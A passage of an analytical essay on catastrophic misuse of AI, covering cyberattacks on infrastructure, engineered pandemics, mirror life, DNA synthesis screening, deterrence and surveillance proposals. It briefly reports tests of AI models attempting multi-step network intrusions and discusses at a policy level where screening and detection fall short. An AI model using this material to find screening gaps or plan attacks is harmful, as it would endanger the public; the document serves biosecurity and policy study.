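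The contrary view is that AI may remove limits that held back past attacks. Human hackers could work on only a few targets at a time, but a small group with many AI agents might attack thousands of utilities at once and attack them again during the recovery. Power, communications and fuel supplies depend on one another, so a failure of all three at once would be much harder to repair than a failure of one. Some damage would also be physical, and large electrical transformers can take more than a year to replace. Toner accepts that a single attack with advanced AI, whether on critical infrastructure or with a pathogen, could kill thousands or millions of people.

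Tests from 2026 suggest that openly available AI could not yet support such a campaign. In one test, AISI asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model, got only to about step 11 on average, even though nobody was defending the network. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model did break into Hugging Face, a real company with defenses, but breaking into one company is still far from disabling a continent's utilities.

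In the next few years, a small group could plausibly kill many people by shutting down hospitals, or a region's power in winter. A cyber attack alone seems unlikely to cause devastation on Bostrom's scale, unless a shared weakness, perhaps in cryptography, lets attackers into most systems and blocks the usual way of repairing them. Cyber attacks could also make other disasters worse. An intruder might steal research on dangerous pathogens, or disable the computers that hospitals and health agencies use to track an outbreak someone else started.

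## Engineered pandemics: whether harm can be contained after release

A contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from the person who released it, and people can pass it on before they know they have it. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but engineers can restore infected computers, while deaths from a disease are irreversible. One release could therefore be enough to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

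Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all AI leaders say in private that they fear a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. Axios calls this plausible but not likely. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put a 12 percent chance on AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. That would include a very expensive cyberattack, so the figure is not an estimate of pandemic risk.

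### Why biology may favor the attacker

Amodei expects little from defense once an attack has begun, because a pathogen spreads on its own while defenders must quickly organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage would be done before they could respond, unless they acted extremely fast, which he thinks is rare. He supports research on better defenses, but would rely mainly on prevention until they shift the balance between attack and defense.

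The study that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite on this point in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a 2025 RAND paper by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues. As Stephen Turner (2025) summarizes it in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the study compares attackers and defenders in five respects:

- **Speed:** pathogens multiply exponentially, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
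- **Cost:** an attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defending against it costs billions.
- **Range of threats:** there are more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants. An attacker needs one, and defenders must prepare for all of them.
- **Tolerance for failure:** attackers can fail and try again, but one failure by defenders could be catastrophic.
- **Access to tools and knowledge:** defenders have more money, better laboratories and open science, while attackers must work in secret.

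Only the last of these favors defenders, and Turner warns that cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode it.

The variety of possible pathogens is a more serious problem for defenders than the cost of vaccines. If an attack costs $500,000 and a vaccine program costs $10 billion, the defender spends 20,000 times as much as the attacker, but rich countries can afford that, and the vaccine protects against that disease no matter who releases it. However, nobody can stockpile vaccines against every possible pathogen.

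Better AI may not close the gap either. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that defense needs deeper knowledge than offense, because repairing a living thing is harder than damaging it and a medicine has to be safe. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Both arguments count against Zuckerberg's claim that defenders will win by getting more intelligence from the same models. But they are mainly about cures, whereas an air filter can remove a virus from a room even if nobody understands how the virus works.

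*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the problem to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against nuclear missiles. An impermeable shield proved impossible despite heavy investment. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a missile shield has to stop nearly every missile when each one that gets through can destroy a city. Defenders against a disease can miss many infections and still end the outbreak, as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average.

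In 2003, health authorities stopped SARS after about 8,100 known cases, without a vaccine, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This worked partly because people with SARS were most contagious after they became ill. COVID-19 often spread before people had symptoms, and the same methods failed in most countries. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024), in *The New Bioweapons*, argue that the virus's modest lethality limited deaths more than any success in controlling the disease did. A deadlier virus that spread the same way would probably have frightened people into more caution, but that caution might not have been enough.

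### What it takes to make an outbreak shrink

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows while this number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. If several measures work independently, their effects multiply:

R = R0 × (1 - r1) × (1 - r2) × (1 - r3)

Here R0 is the reproduction number with no measures in place, and r1, r2 and r3 are the fractions by which three measures reduce spread. Suppose R0 is 3. If masks cut spread by 30 percent and cleaner air cuts it by 40 percent, R is still 1.26 and the outbreak grows. If staying home when sick cuts spread by a further 25 percent, R falls to about 0.95 and the outbreak shrinks.

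The table assumes that people mix at random, that they keep up the measures throughout, and that an infected person passes the disease on about eight days after catching it. With no measures, cases would double roughly every five days.

| Measures | R | Change in new cases over 100 days | Eventual size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | up about a millionfold | 94% of the population |
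| Masks and cleaner air | 1.26 | up about 18-fold | 38% of the population |
| Masks, cleaner air and staying home | 0.95 | down by about half | about 18 people for each initial case |

Measures too weak to stop an outbreak can still prevent many infections. Masks and cleaner air alone leave R above one, but they reduce the share of people who eventually catch the disease from 94 to 38 percent. They also slow the outbreak, which gives researchers more time to develop a vaccine.

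When a measure protects some people completely and others not at all, the share of people who need protection is

1 - 1/R0

The share of people who must be protected to stop an outbreak from growing is 67 percent if R0 is 3 and 90 percent if it is 10. If the protective measure is imperfect, more people need it. When R0 is 3, a vaccine that prevents 80 percent of infections would have to reach 83 percent of people, and one that prevents only 60 percent could not stop the outbreak by itself even if everyone took it.

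Buterin's imaginary pandemic, in which about 60 percent of people follow advice on masks and staying home, shows how one defense can make up for the limits of another. Even if the advice fully protected everyone who followed it, an R0 of 3 would fall only to 1.2. Air filters that cut the remaining spread by 20 percent would then lower it to 0.96, and the outbreak would shrink.

### When the average hides a vulnerable group

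The 67 percent rule assumes that protected and unprotected people mix at random. Suppose 80 percent of people have full protection and the other 20 percent have none. If everyone mixes at random and R0 is 3, each infected person infects only 0.6 others on average, because most of their contacts are protected, and the outbreak dies out.

Now suppose that unprotected people have 80 percent of their contacts with one another. Each infected person then infects 2.4 others in the group, and the outbreak spreads until about 88 percent of the group has caught the disease. That is almost 18 percent of the whole population, even though average protection looked more than sufficient. When R0 is 3, an outbreak can grow among unprotected people if they have more than a third of their contacts with one another.

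Measles often spreads this way, through a school or religious community where few people are vaccinated, even though most of the country is immune. Globally, the unprotected group could be whole countries that receive vaccines last. If 20 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people formed such a group, about 1.5 billion people would catch the disease. A pathogen that keeps spreading among them also has more chances to evolve and infect vaccinated people elsewhere.

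Protection against a disease therefore depends on who is protected as well as how many people are, but it isn't set by the weakest link alone. One unprotected person surrounded by immune people adds little danger, unlike an open computer that gives an intruder access to a whole network. The danger comes from contact between unprotected people. Defenders can reduce it by first protecting people who meet many others, such as nurses and bus drivers, since each could otherwise infect more people than average.

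### How much a few weeks are worth

If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million after 100 days, or 20 doublings. An outbreak can grow at that rate early on, but growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. After 70 days there would be only about 16,000 cases, so a response that begins on day 70 instead of day 100 faces about one sixty-fourth as many cases.

The difference lasts after the outbreak begins to shrink. Suppose R falls to 0.945 (the unrounded figure for all three measures in the table) when about a million people have just caught the disease. It will spread from them to about 18 million more people before the outbreak ends. If R had fallen 30 days earlier, when about 16,000 people had just caught the disease, it would have spread to only about 280,000 more.

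Defenders who act late can partly make up for it with stronger measures. If they cut R to 0.5 instead of 0.945, the million newly infected people would lead to only about one million further infections instead of 18 million. At an R of 0.945, new cases would also take about 100 days to halve, and people may abandon the measures before then. Defenders should therefore aim for an R well below one, even though just below one is enough in theory.

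An early warning is useful only if officials act on it quickly. If a monitoring system raises an alarm 30 days sooner but officials spend those 30 days deciding whether to believe it, the outbreak is just as large when they act. They might have good reasons to hesitate, because closing schools and airports over a false alarm would be expensive and would make people less likely to obey the next order.

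### Whether physical defenses could hold

The strongest case that society could survive an engineered pandemic is also a RAND study. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, asked whether equipment such as masks, filters and monitoring systems could protect the United States until medicines or vaccines were ready. They considered three threats that could be near the worst possible:

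| Scenario | Problem | Main physical defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A lethal disease spreads from person to person too quickly for vaccines | Reusable respirators and cleaner air |
| Silent | A disease infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms | Genetic monitoring of wastewater and nasal swabs, as well as the defenses above |
| Saturating | A pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment | Sealed suits and shelters with filtered air |

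They concluded that defense is plausible in all three cases, with investments a single government could afford. Aman Patel worked on both this study and the RAND study that found an advantage for attackers. The results are compatible because attackers' present advantage could shrink if a country bought the right equipment in advance.

Patel and colleagues' conclusion depends on a nearly ideal response, with swift government action and wide public cooperation, which they assumed so that they could test the equipment separately from human behavior. They showed that containment may be physically possible, which answers people who think an engineered pandemic would be unstoppable. They did not test whether a real government would buy the equipment in time or whether the public would use it, and COVID-19 gives little reason for confidence about either.

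Strong defenses might also discourage an attack. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call their proposed American strategy "deterrence by resilience". A group that expects its outbreak to fail has less reason to spend years preparing one. But someone determined to cause mass death might look for a different pathogen or a less prepared country, and an attacker acting on a delusion might not consider the odds.

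#### Finding an unknown disease

Most disease tests look for a known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests searching wastewater for fragments whose numbers are growing almost exponentially. Even common harmless microbes usually do not keep doubling in number every few days.

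A new pathogen would contribute only a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage, so Patel and colleagues recommend reading 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft waste at ten major international airports. If one fragment in a billion came from the new pathogen, the system would detect about 145 a day. They would also read 16 million longer fragments a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers, or about 1,600 per person. Neither method depends on people feeling ill, so both could work against a disease that spreads without symptoms.

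More sensitive monitoring gives earlier warning, but each improvement gains only limited time. If cases double every five days, a system that can detect an outbreak 100 times smaller will detect it about 33 days sooner. That is still very valuable, because defenders learn of the outbreak when it has only 1% as many cases.

Wastewater monitoring is already in use, though mostly for known diseases such as polio and COVID-19. US health authorities have also collected wastewater from aircraft at several airports. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 study by St-Onge and colleagues on using aircraft wastewater to monitor pandemics worldwide. The daily volumes in the RAND plan are targets for a system the country would have to build, and nobody has tested such a system against a deliberate release.

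#### Respirators and clean air

Respirators and air cleaners do not have to be tailored to a particular pathogen, so they work from the first day of an outbreak if people already have them.

For the fast scenario, Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable respirators for the vital workforce. These respirators have a flexible facepiece and replaceable filters, and should also filter the air the wearer breathes out. Many respirators release that air unfiltered through a valve, so they protect the wearer but not the people nearby.

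Respirators can reduce exposure much more when both the infected person and the healthy person wear them. Suppose a respirator removes 90 percent of the virus from the air passing through it. If only one of the two people wears one, the healthy person's exposure falls by 90 percent. If both do, it falls by 99 percent, because only a tenth of the virus gets out and only a tenth of that gets in. A respirator that fits badly or is worn around the neck protects much less.

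The same plan calls for enough air cleaning in vital workplaces to equal 2.5 air changes an hour, which means removing as much virus as bringing in 2.5 times the room's volume of fresh air every hour would. If ventilation already provides one air change an hour and the air is well mixed, adding this cleaning reduces the amount of virus in the room by about 71 percent. It protects people less when they talk face to face, because one can breathe in the other's breath before it reaches a filter.

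Filters are proven to remove particles, but it is less certain how many infections they prevent outside a laboratory, and that depends on where people catch the disease. Clean air at work, for example, does not help someone who catches it at home. Amodei also mentions far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. It works well in test chambers, but there is less evidence from ordinary buildings.

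Deploying masks and air-cleaning systems is a larger problem than developing the technology. Hospitals ran short of masks within weeks in 2020, when many countries tried to buy them at once. In 2023, the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious particles in buildings, but it applies only where owners or local rules adopt it. Unlike an emergency stockpile, clean air reduces colds and flu every year, so an employer might pay for it without expecting an attack, and it keeps working when people are tired of following instructions.

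The main purpose of equipment for the vital workforce is to keep food, water, power and medical care available while people wait for a vaccine, though it would not prevent every death. Maintaining these services could keep a terrible pandemic from causing civilization to collapse, since a disease that kills 5 percent of people would do far more harm if the survivors also lost their food and electricity.

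#### Vaccines in 100 days

The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for a future pandemic. In the newsletter essay *The Defender's Advantage*, aghuff argues that this speed would be decisive against a pathogen that changes slowly, because one well-matched vaccine can end the emergency. It would help much less against a virus like influenza that keeps evolving to escape immunity.

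A faster vaccine is far more valuable if other measures have slowed the outbreak. With an R of 1.26, as in the earlier table, new cases would grow about 18-fold in 100 days but about 12,000-fold in 326 days if enough people remained to infect. With an R of 3, they would grow about a millionfold even in 100 days, and most people might catch the disease before a vaccine reached them. Respirators and clean air can therefore keep many people uninfected until a vaccine is available to protect them.

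The 100 days begin when health authorities recognize the threat, so they exclude any time the disease was spreading unnoticed, as well as the time it takes to vaccinate the world. At the end of 2021, about a year after mass COVID-19 vaccination began, more than 40 percent of people worldwide had not received a dose. A vaccine can be a best-shot defense in the laboratory, where one success is enough, but it protects people only after factories produce it, transport companies deliver it and clinics administer it.

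AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick in 2020. Scientists had a candidate for one of the main COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genome. If design takes 10 of 326 days, eliminating it shortens the process by only 3 percent. AI could save more time by predicting which candidates will fail or by making trials and manufacturing more efficient.

AI could also help with viruses that change. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work by Thadani and colleagues, who used data from before the COVID-19 pandemic to forecast how viruses might escape immunity. If such forecasts became reliable, developers could design vaccines for variants that did not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues also mention broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses, so a government could stockpile them before knowing which virus it will face.

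### AI for the defenders

OpenAI is trying to give people who work on these defenses an early advantage. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine, and in May it launched the Rosalind Biodefense program. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for vetted developers to use the model on work such as early detection, preparedness and epidemic modeling. Qualified groups anywhere can apply. Selected US government agencies and allied partners can also get access for public health and biodefense.

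The first participants work on several parts of the problem:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model for screening orders of synthetic DNA.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether AI can help scientists choose better candidates for medicines and vaccines.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in a system that engineers proteins for treatments and helps characterize new threats.
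- CEPI has access for its work on the 100-day goal, including vaccines for an Ebola outbreak that was under way when OpenAI announced the program.

The program gives vetted defenders access to abilities that other users don't have. If everyone had the same model with the same restrictions, safeguards against misuse might also block a vaccine researcher who needs to ask about a dangerous virus. A dishonest employee of a trusted institution could still get access, but OpenAI can monitor use and withdraw permission.

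OpenAI's announcement describes plans and partnerships but gives no measurements of faster vaccines or earlier warnings. In its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises to measure results and says its work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures. It also acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and public trust. This makes a head start in biology harder to use than one in software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

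Others want governments to invest more. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) added AI as the sixteenth priority on the commission's list of technologies that the United States should develop against biological threats. It called for spending on AI-assisted disease monitoring, diagnosis and medical countermeasures. Cleaner air and stockpiled respirators also deserve a large share of any such spending, because they would help even if AI made vaccine design much faster but the later steps stayed slow.

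### Mirror life

Some threats might defeat almost all of these defenses. The one that worries scientists most is mirror life, organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Many biological molecules have a "handedness", meaning that they can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form. Proteins have the same handedness in all known life, and so does DNA. The body's chemistry depends on this because molecules of the wrong handedness often don't fit together, much as a right-handed glove does not fit a left hand.

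Nobody has made a mirror organism. In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned about the danger of creating one, and an accompanying report concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei writes that the enzymes that break down ordinary organisms might not work on mirror bacteria, which could then multiply without control, crowd out other life and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. He stresses that both the creation of mirror life and its effects are highly uncertain.

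Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to compete with ordinary bacteria, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. But an organism that nothing can eat or infect could spread even if it grew slowly, and researchers cannot safely test this by releasing one.

Mirror bacteria would fall under RAND's saturating scenario, and a reproduction number below one would be little reassurance. That number counts only infections passed from person to person, but bacteria living in soil and water could keep infecting people who never met a patient. Isolating patients helps only if people are the main source of infection. Vaccines might also fail, because the immune system recognizes many mirror molecules poorly. Ordinary genetic monitoring could miss the bacteria because it uses enzymes made to read DNA of the normal handedness.

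Filters would still work because they trap particles by their physical properties, not their chemistry, so people in sealed shelters might survive. However, Patel and colleagues present shelters and suits as designs that still need prototypes, tests and answers to basic questions about performance. Shelters also would not protect the crops, forests and animals outside. If mirror bacteria killed enough of those, the people inside would eventually run out of food.

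The scientists who raised the alarm therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Some of these scientists had been interested in building mirror cells themselves. The group did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make longer-lasting medicines.

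Restraint is more likely to work for mirror life than for most dangerous technologies. Making a mirror organism would be extremely difficult, few laboratories could attempt it, and their staff would die along with everyone else if the worst fears were correct. But a single laboratory that wrongly judged the work safe could undo everyone else's caution, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Amodei also warns that an AI far more capable than any he knew of when he wrote his essay might work out how to make mirror life much sooner, and help someone do it. In that case, defenders could not count on having the decades that the scientists forecast.

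## Whether attempts can be stopped before they succeed

If defenders cannot contain some pathogens after release, they have to stop attacks with those pathogens during preparation. A plotter may need to raise money, buy equipment and materials, find help, practice and reach a target, and somebody might notice at any of these steps. The plotter must get through every step unnoticed, while defenders may need to notice only one. During preparation, the situation is therefore closer to the reverse of the common saying that defenders must succeed every time and attackers only once.

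### How small chances of detection add up

Suppose a plot takes n steps and the authorities have an independent chance d of detecting it at each one. The chance that it goes undetected from start to finish is

(1 - d)^n

Many weak checks can together detect most plots. If a plot takes ten steps and each carries an independent 20 percent chance of detection, about 89 percent of such plots will be detected.

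This gives defenders a strong advantage, but the advantage shrinks as the number of plots grows. Among 20 independent plots with the same odds, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 90 percent. Every plot in the table has ten steps.

| Chance of detection at each step | Chance that one plot goes undetected | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | almost 100% |
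| 20% | 11% | 90% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 44% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

Better detection at every step greatly reduces the chance that a plot goes unnoticed, because the plotters must escape detection each time. Suppose there are 20 independent plots, each with ten steps, and each step has an independent 20 percent chance of being detected. The chance that at least one plot escapes detection is about 90 percent. Raising the detection rate to 40 percent per step cuts that chance to about 11 percent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how many plots the authorities have missed. An undetected plot can also fail because the plotters lack skill, as most of Aum Shinrikyo's did.

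AI could reduce the number of steps at which someone might notice a plot. A plotter who asks a model for advice does not have to approach a chemist who might call the police. If ten observable steps become five, the chance of going undetected rises from 11 to 33 percent. A company that hosts a model can restore some of the lost chances of detection by watching for suspicious requests, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model that runs on the plotter's own computer.

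### Careful plotters, second tries and fast attacks

Detection at one step is rarely independent of detection at the next. Suppose half of all plotters are careless, with a 40 percent chance of detection at each step, and the other half are careful enough never to be detected. The average chance of detection at the first step is still 20 percent, but about half of all plots now get through ten steps undetected, compared with 11 percent if every plot had an independent 20 percent chance of detection at each step. More checks of the same kind would not help, because the careful half would pass those too, so defenders would need a different kind of check.

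The same weakness in policing can also affect every plot. If it lets through either all 20 plots or none, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 11 percent instead of 90. This reduces the risk from a weapon that needs only one success. It is less reassuring for weapons that destroy one city at a time, because if one plot goes undetected, all 20 do.

The consequences of detection matter as much as detection itself. If a check catches 90 percent of malicious attempts and every failed attempt leads to arrest, a plotter has a 10 percent chance of getting through. If failure leads only to a refusal and he can try 20 times, his chance is 88 percent. Even if only half of refusals led to arrest, his chance would never exceed about 18 percent, however many times he tried. A supplier who turns away a suspicious customer therefore protects society much better by also reporting him.

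Investigators have less time to discover a fast attack. If they have a 1 percent chance of discovering a plot on any given day, a plot that takes 100 days escapes discovery 37 percent of the time, and one that takes ten days escapes 90 percent of the time. If the police then need a week to act, the ten-day plot must be discovered in its first three days, and 97 percent of such plots are not discovered in time. Many cyber attacks are fast, and investigators who notice one may not know where the attacker is.

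A slow response can bring an attack forward. In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo learned that the Japanese police were preparing to raid the sect. It carried out its subway attack two days before the raid, apparently to disrupt it.

### Whom the threat of punishment deters

Punishment prevents many crimes that the police never detect, because people expect to get caught. Suppose success is worth B to a potential criminal, punishment would cost him C, and he expects to be caught, and to lose his gain, with probability p. The crime is worth attempting only if

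(1 - p)B > pC

A thief who hopes for $100,000 and considers prison as bad as losing $1 million will not attempt the theft once the chance of being caught exceeds about 9 percent. For someone who expects to die in the attack or does not mind prison, punishment is almost no deterrent, and the attempt looks worthwhile at almost any chance of success. Arresting someone who has already released a pathogen is also too late to prevent the attack. Bostrom concludes that if a technology is destructive enough, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

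Deterrence still works on people around the attacker. A helper may want money, or may share the attacker's grievance without wanting to die for it. If a plot needs four helpers and each has an independent 20 percent chance of informing the police, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one will. Rewards and protection for informants would raise that figure. A lone attacker who relies on AI instead of helpers avoids this risk, so the danger from very small groups may grow even if the number of willing people does not.

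Suppliers are even easier to deter. A company that sells laboratory materials wants to stay in business, so the threat of losing its customers can make it screen orders it would otherwise fill without checking.

Groups with political aims also have something to protect, such as territory, members or public sympathy. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, as a form of deterrence in its own right. It should work best against states and organizations that expect to survive, but only if investigators can identify them, and the FBI took years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters case. Aum had something to protect, since it hoped to rule Japan, but it attacked anyway.

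### DNA synthesis as a chokepoint

Since the most dangerous people are the hardest to deter, defenders look for chokepoints, which are supplies or services that an attacker must use and that someone can monitor or restrict. The clearest historical example is nuclear material. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, considered one crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. The obstacle to building such a bomb was the material, which is hard to make and controlled by governments. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had a nuclear weapon.

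In biology, the most discussed chokepoint is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from companies that make it to order and use to develop vaccines, tests and medicines. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that in 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organizations began working on ways to prevent misuse. The worry is that a buyer might be able to make a dangerous virus without first obtaining a sample of it. Governments were slow to act. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006 without adequate vetting, but screening stayed largely voluntary for decades afterward.

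#### What providers check

A careful provider of synthetic nucleic acids screens both the order and the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains that software first compares the order with databases of genetic sequences from regulated pathogens. A match is called a sequence of concern. Vaccine researchers often need these sequences, so a match does not prove bad intent, and the provider must then find out whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence.

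*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on a tiered approach, in which providers verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, also check that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it. This concentrates the expensive human work on a small share of orders. Cost is still a major reason many providers do not screen, although one estimate puts the legitimacy check at only £0.95 per gene-length order.

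#### How well screening works

The most alarming test was a May 2024 study that predates the present rules. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two colleagues found that 36 of 38 companies would supply DNA relevant to the 1918 influenza virus, which American rules restrict. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members promise to screen. The IGSC called the result misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it said that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had correctly screened both the orders and the customer.

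Suppliers can reasonably trust a well-known laboratory for almost every order, and a stranger might have found it harder to buy the same DNA. But if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker worked at the kind of institution a supplier would trust.

Screening software does better than the 2024 study might suggest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool flagged more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 percent of all the sequences correctly. This was a baseline test, so it is a poor guide to how the tools would perform against someone determined to evade them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder test, in which two of four recently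 updated tools were robust to AI-assisted designs and the other two improved after upgrades.

Checks on customers are harder to test than sequence screening, because they depend on conversations and judgment. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, two independent organizations have offered providers blinded tests of their sequence screening since October 2025. Nobody yet offers an equally simple test of whether a salesperson would recognize a customer's false story.

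#### What the law requires

The United States adopted a much stricter policy on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

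- screen orders above a short minimum length with software that NIST has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

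Its largest gap is that private buyers can still use any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, and a lone attacker would be unlikely to apply for a grant. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal *Science*, quotes three scientists who had further concerns. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and leave out the many synthesizers already in use. Esvelt hoped that companies would respond by screening all their customers.

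Congress could close the domestic gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding screening rules, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, has a similar purpose. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American synthesis companies have also endorsed a law covering the whole market, probably because careful companies must compete with cheaper ones that skip the checks. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

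The European Union has no common screening requirement in force. The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on December 16, 2025. According to the proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, national screening rules differ or do not exist. The legislative tracker BILL reports that the Act would require screening and reporting for biotechnology products of concern. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on the proposal in June 2026, when they agreed a position on a separate directive. The United Kingdom's official screening guidance recommends checks but does not require them.

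#### How much the least careful provider matters

Customers can order DNA from abroad, so a provider that does not screen can undo much of what the others achieve. As with any uneven defense, the damage depends on whether an attacker knows where the gap is. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that by 2030 they want more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and public statements to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which providers would let an order through.

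If 80 percent of companies screen orders and each of those catches 90 percent of malicious ones, a buyer who picks a company at random succeeds 28 percent of the time, while a buyer who knows which companies don't screen always succeeds. Keeping the gaps secret therefore makes malicious orders much less likely to succeed, but it also keeps the public from learning which companies are careless. A government inspector who tests every company and publishes only overall results would be a sensible compromise.

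Even imperfect screening makes a plot more likely to be detected. In the earlier ten-step example, suppose that one step is buying DNA and that screening raises the chance of detection at that step from 20 to 72 percent. The chance that a plot goes undetected falls from 11 to about 4 percent, and the chance that at least one of 20 plots goes undetected falls from 90 to about 54 percent. This assumes that suppliers report the orders they refuse, that the police follow up, and that the attacker needs to buy DNA at all. Gronvall notes that attackers can get a dangerous pathogen in other ways, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

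### The case for watching everyone

A chokepoint protects people only from attacks that pass through it. Bostrom considers a world like "easy nukes", where anyone can make a devastating weapon from common materials. In such a world, removing the materials would be impossible, secrecy would eventually fail, and deterrence would not stop everyone. He concludes that states would need "preventive policing", which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack.

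To illustrate an extreme version of surveillance, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides identities unless an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

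Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's population, $140 per person comes to about $1.2 trillion a year. He presents the $140 as a price that technology might reach, not an estimate of the current cost. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

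Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear danger could be a mistake. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might show how to misuse it the next. That would leave hours or days to respond, but a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. One option is to build the system in advance and barely use it. If a single release could kill billions, every country would need such a system, since an attacker could work wherever nobody was watching. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to overrule states that refuse to build one.

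Bostrom claims that if the world is vulnerable in this way, only measures of this kind would give general protection. He does not recommend them or judge whether their benefits outweigh the downsides. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because they are already well known.

### Abuse, error and tyranny

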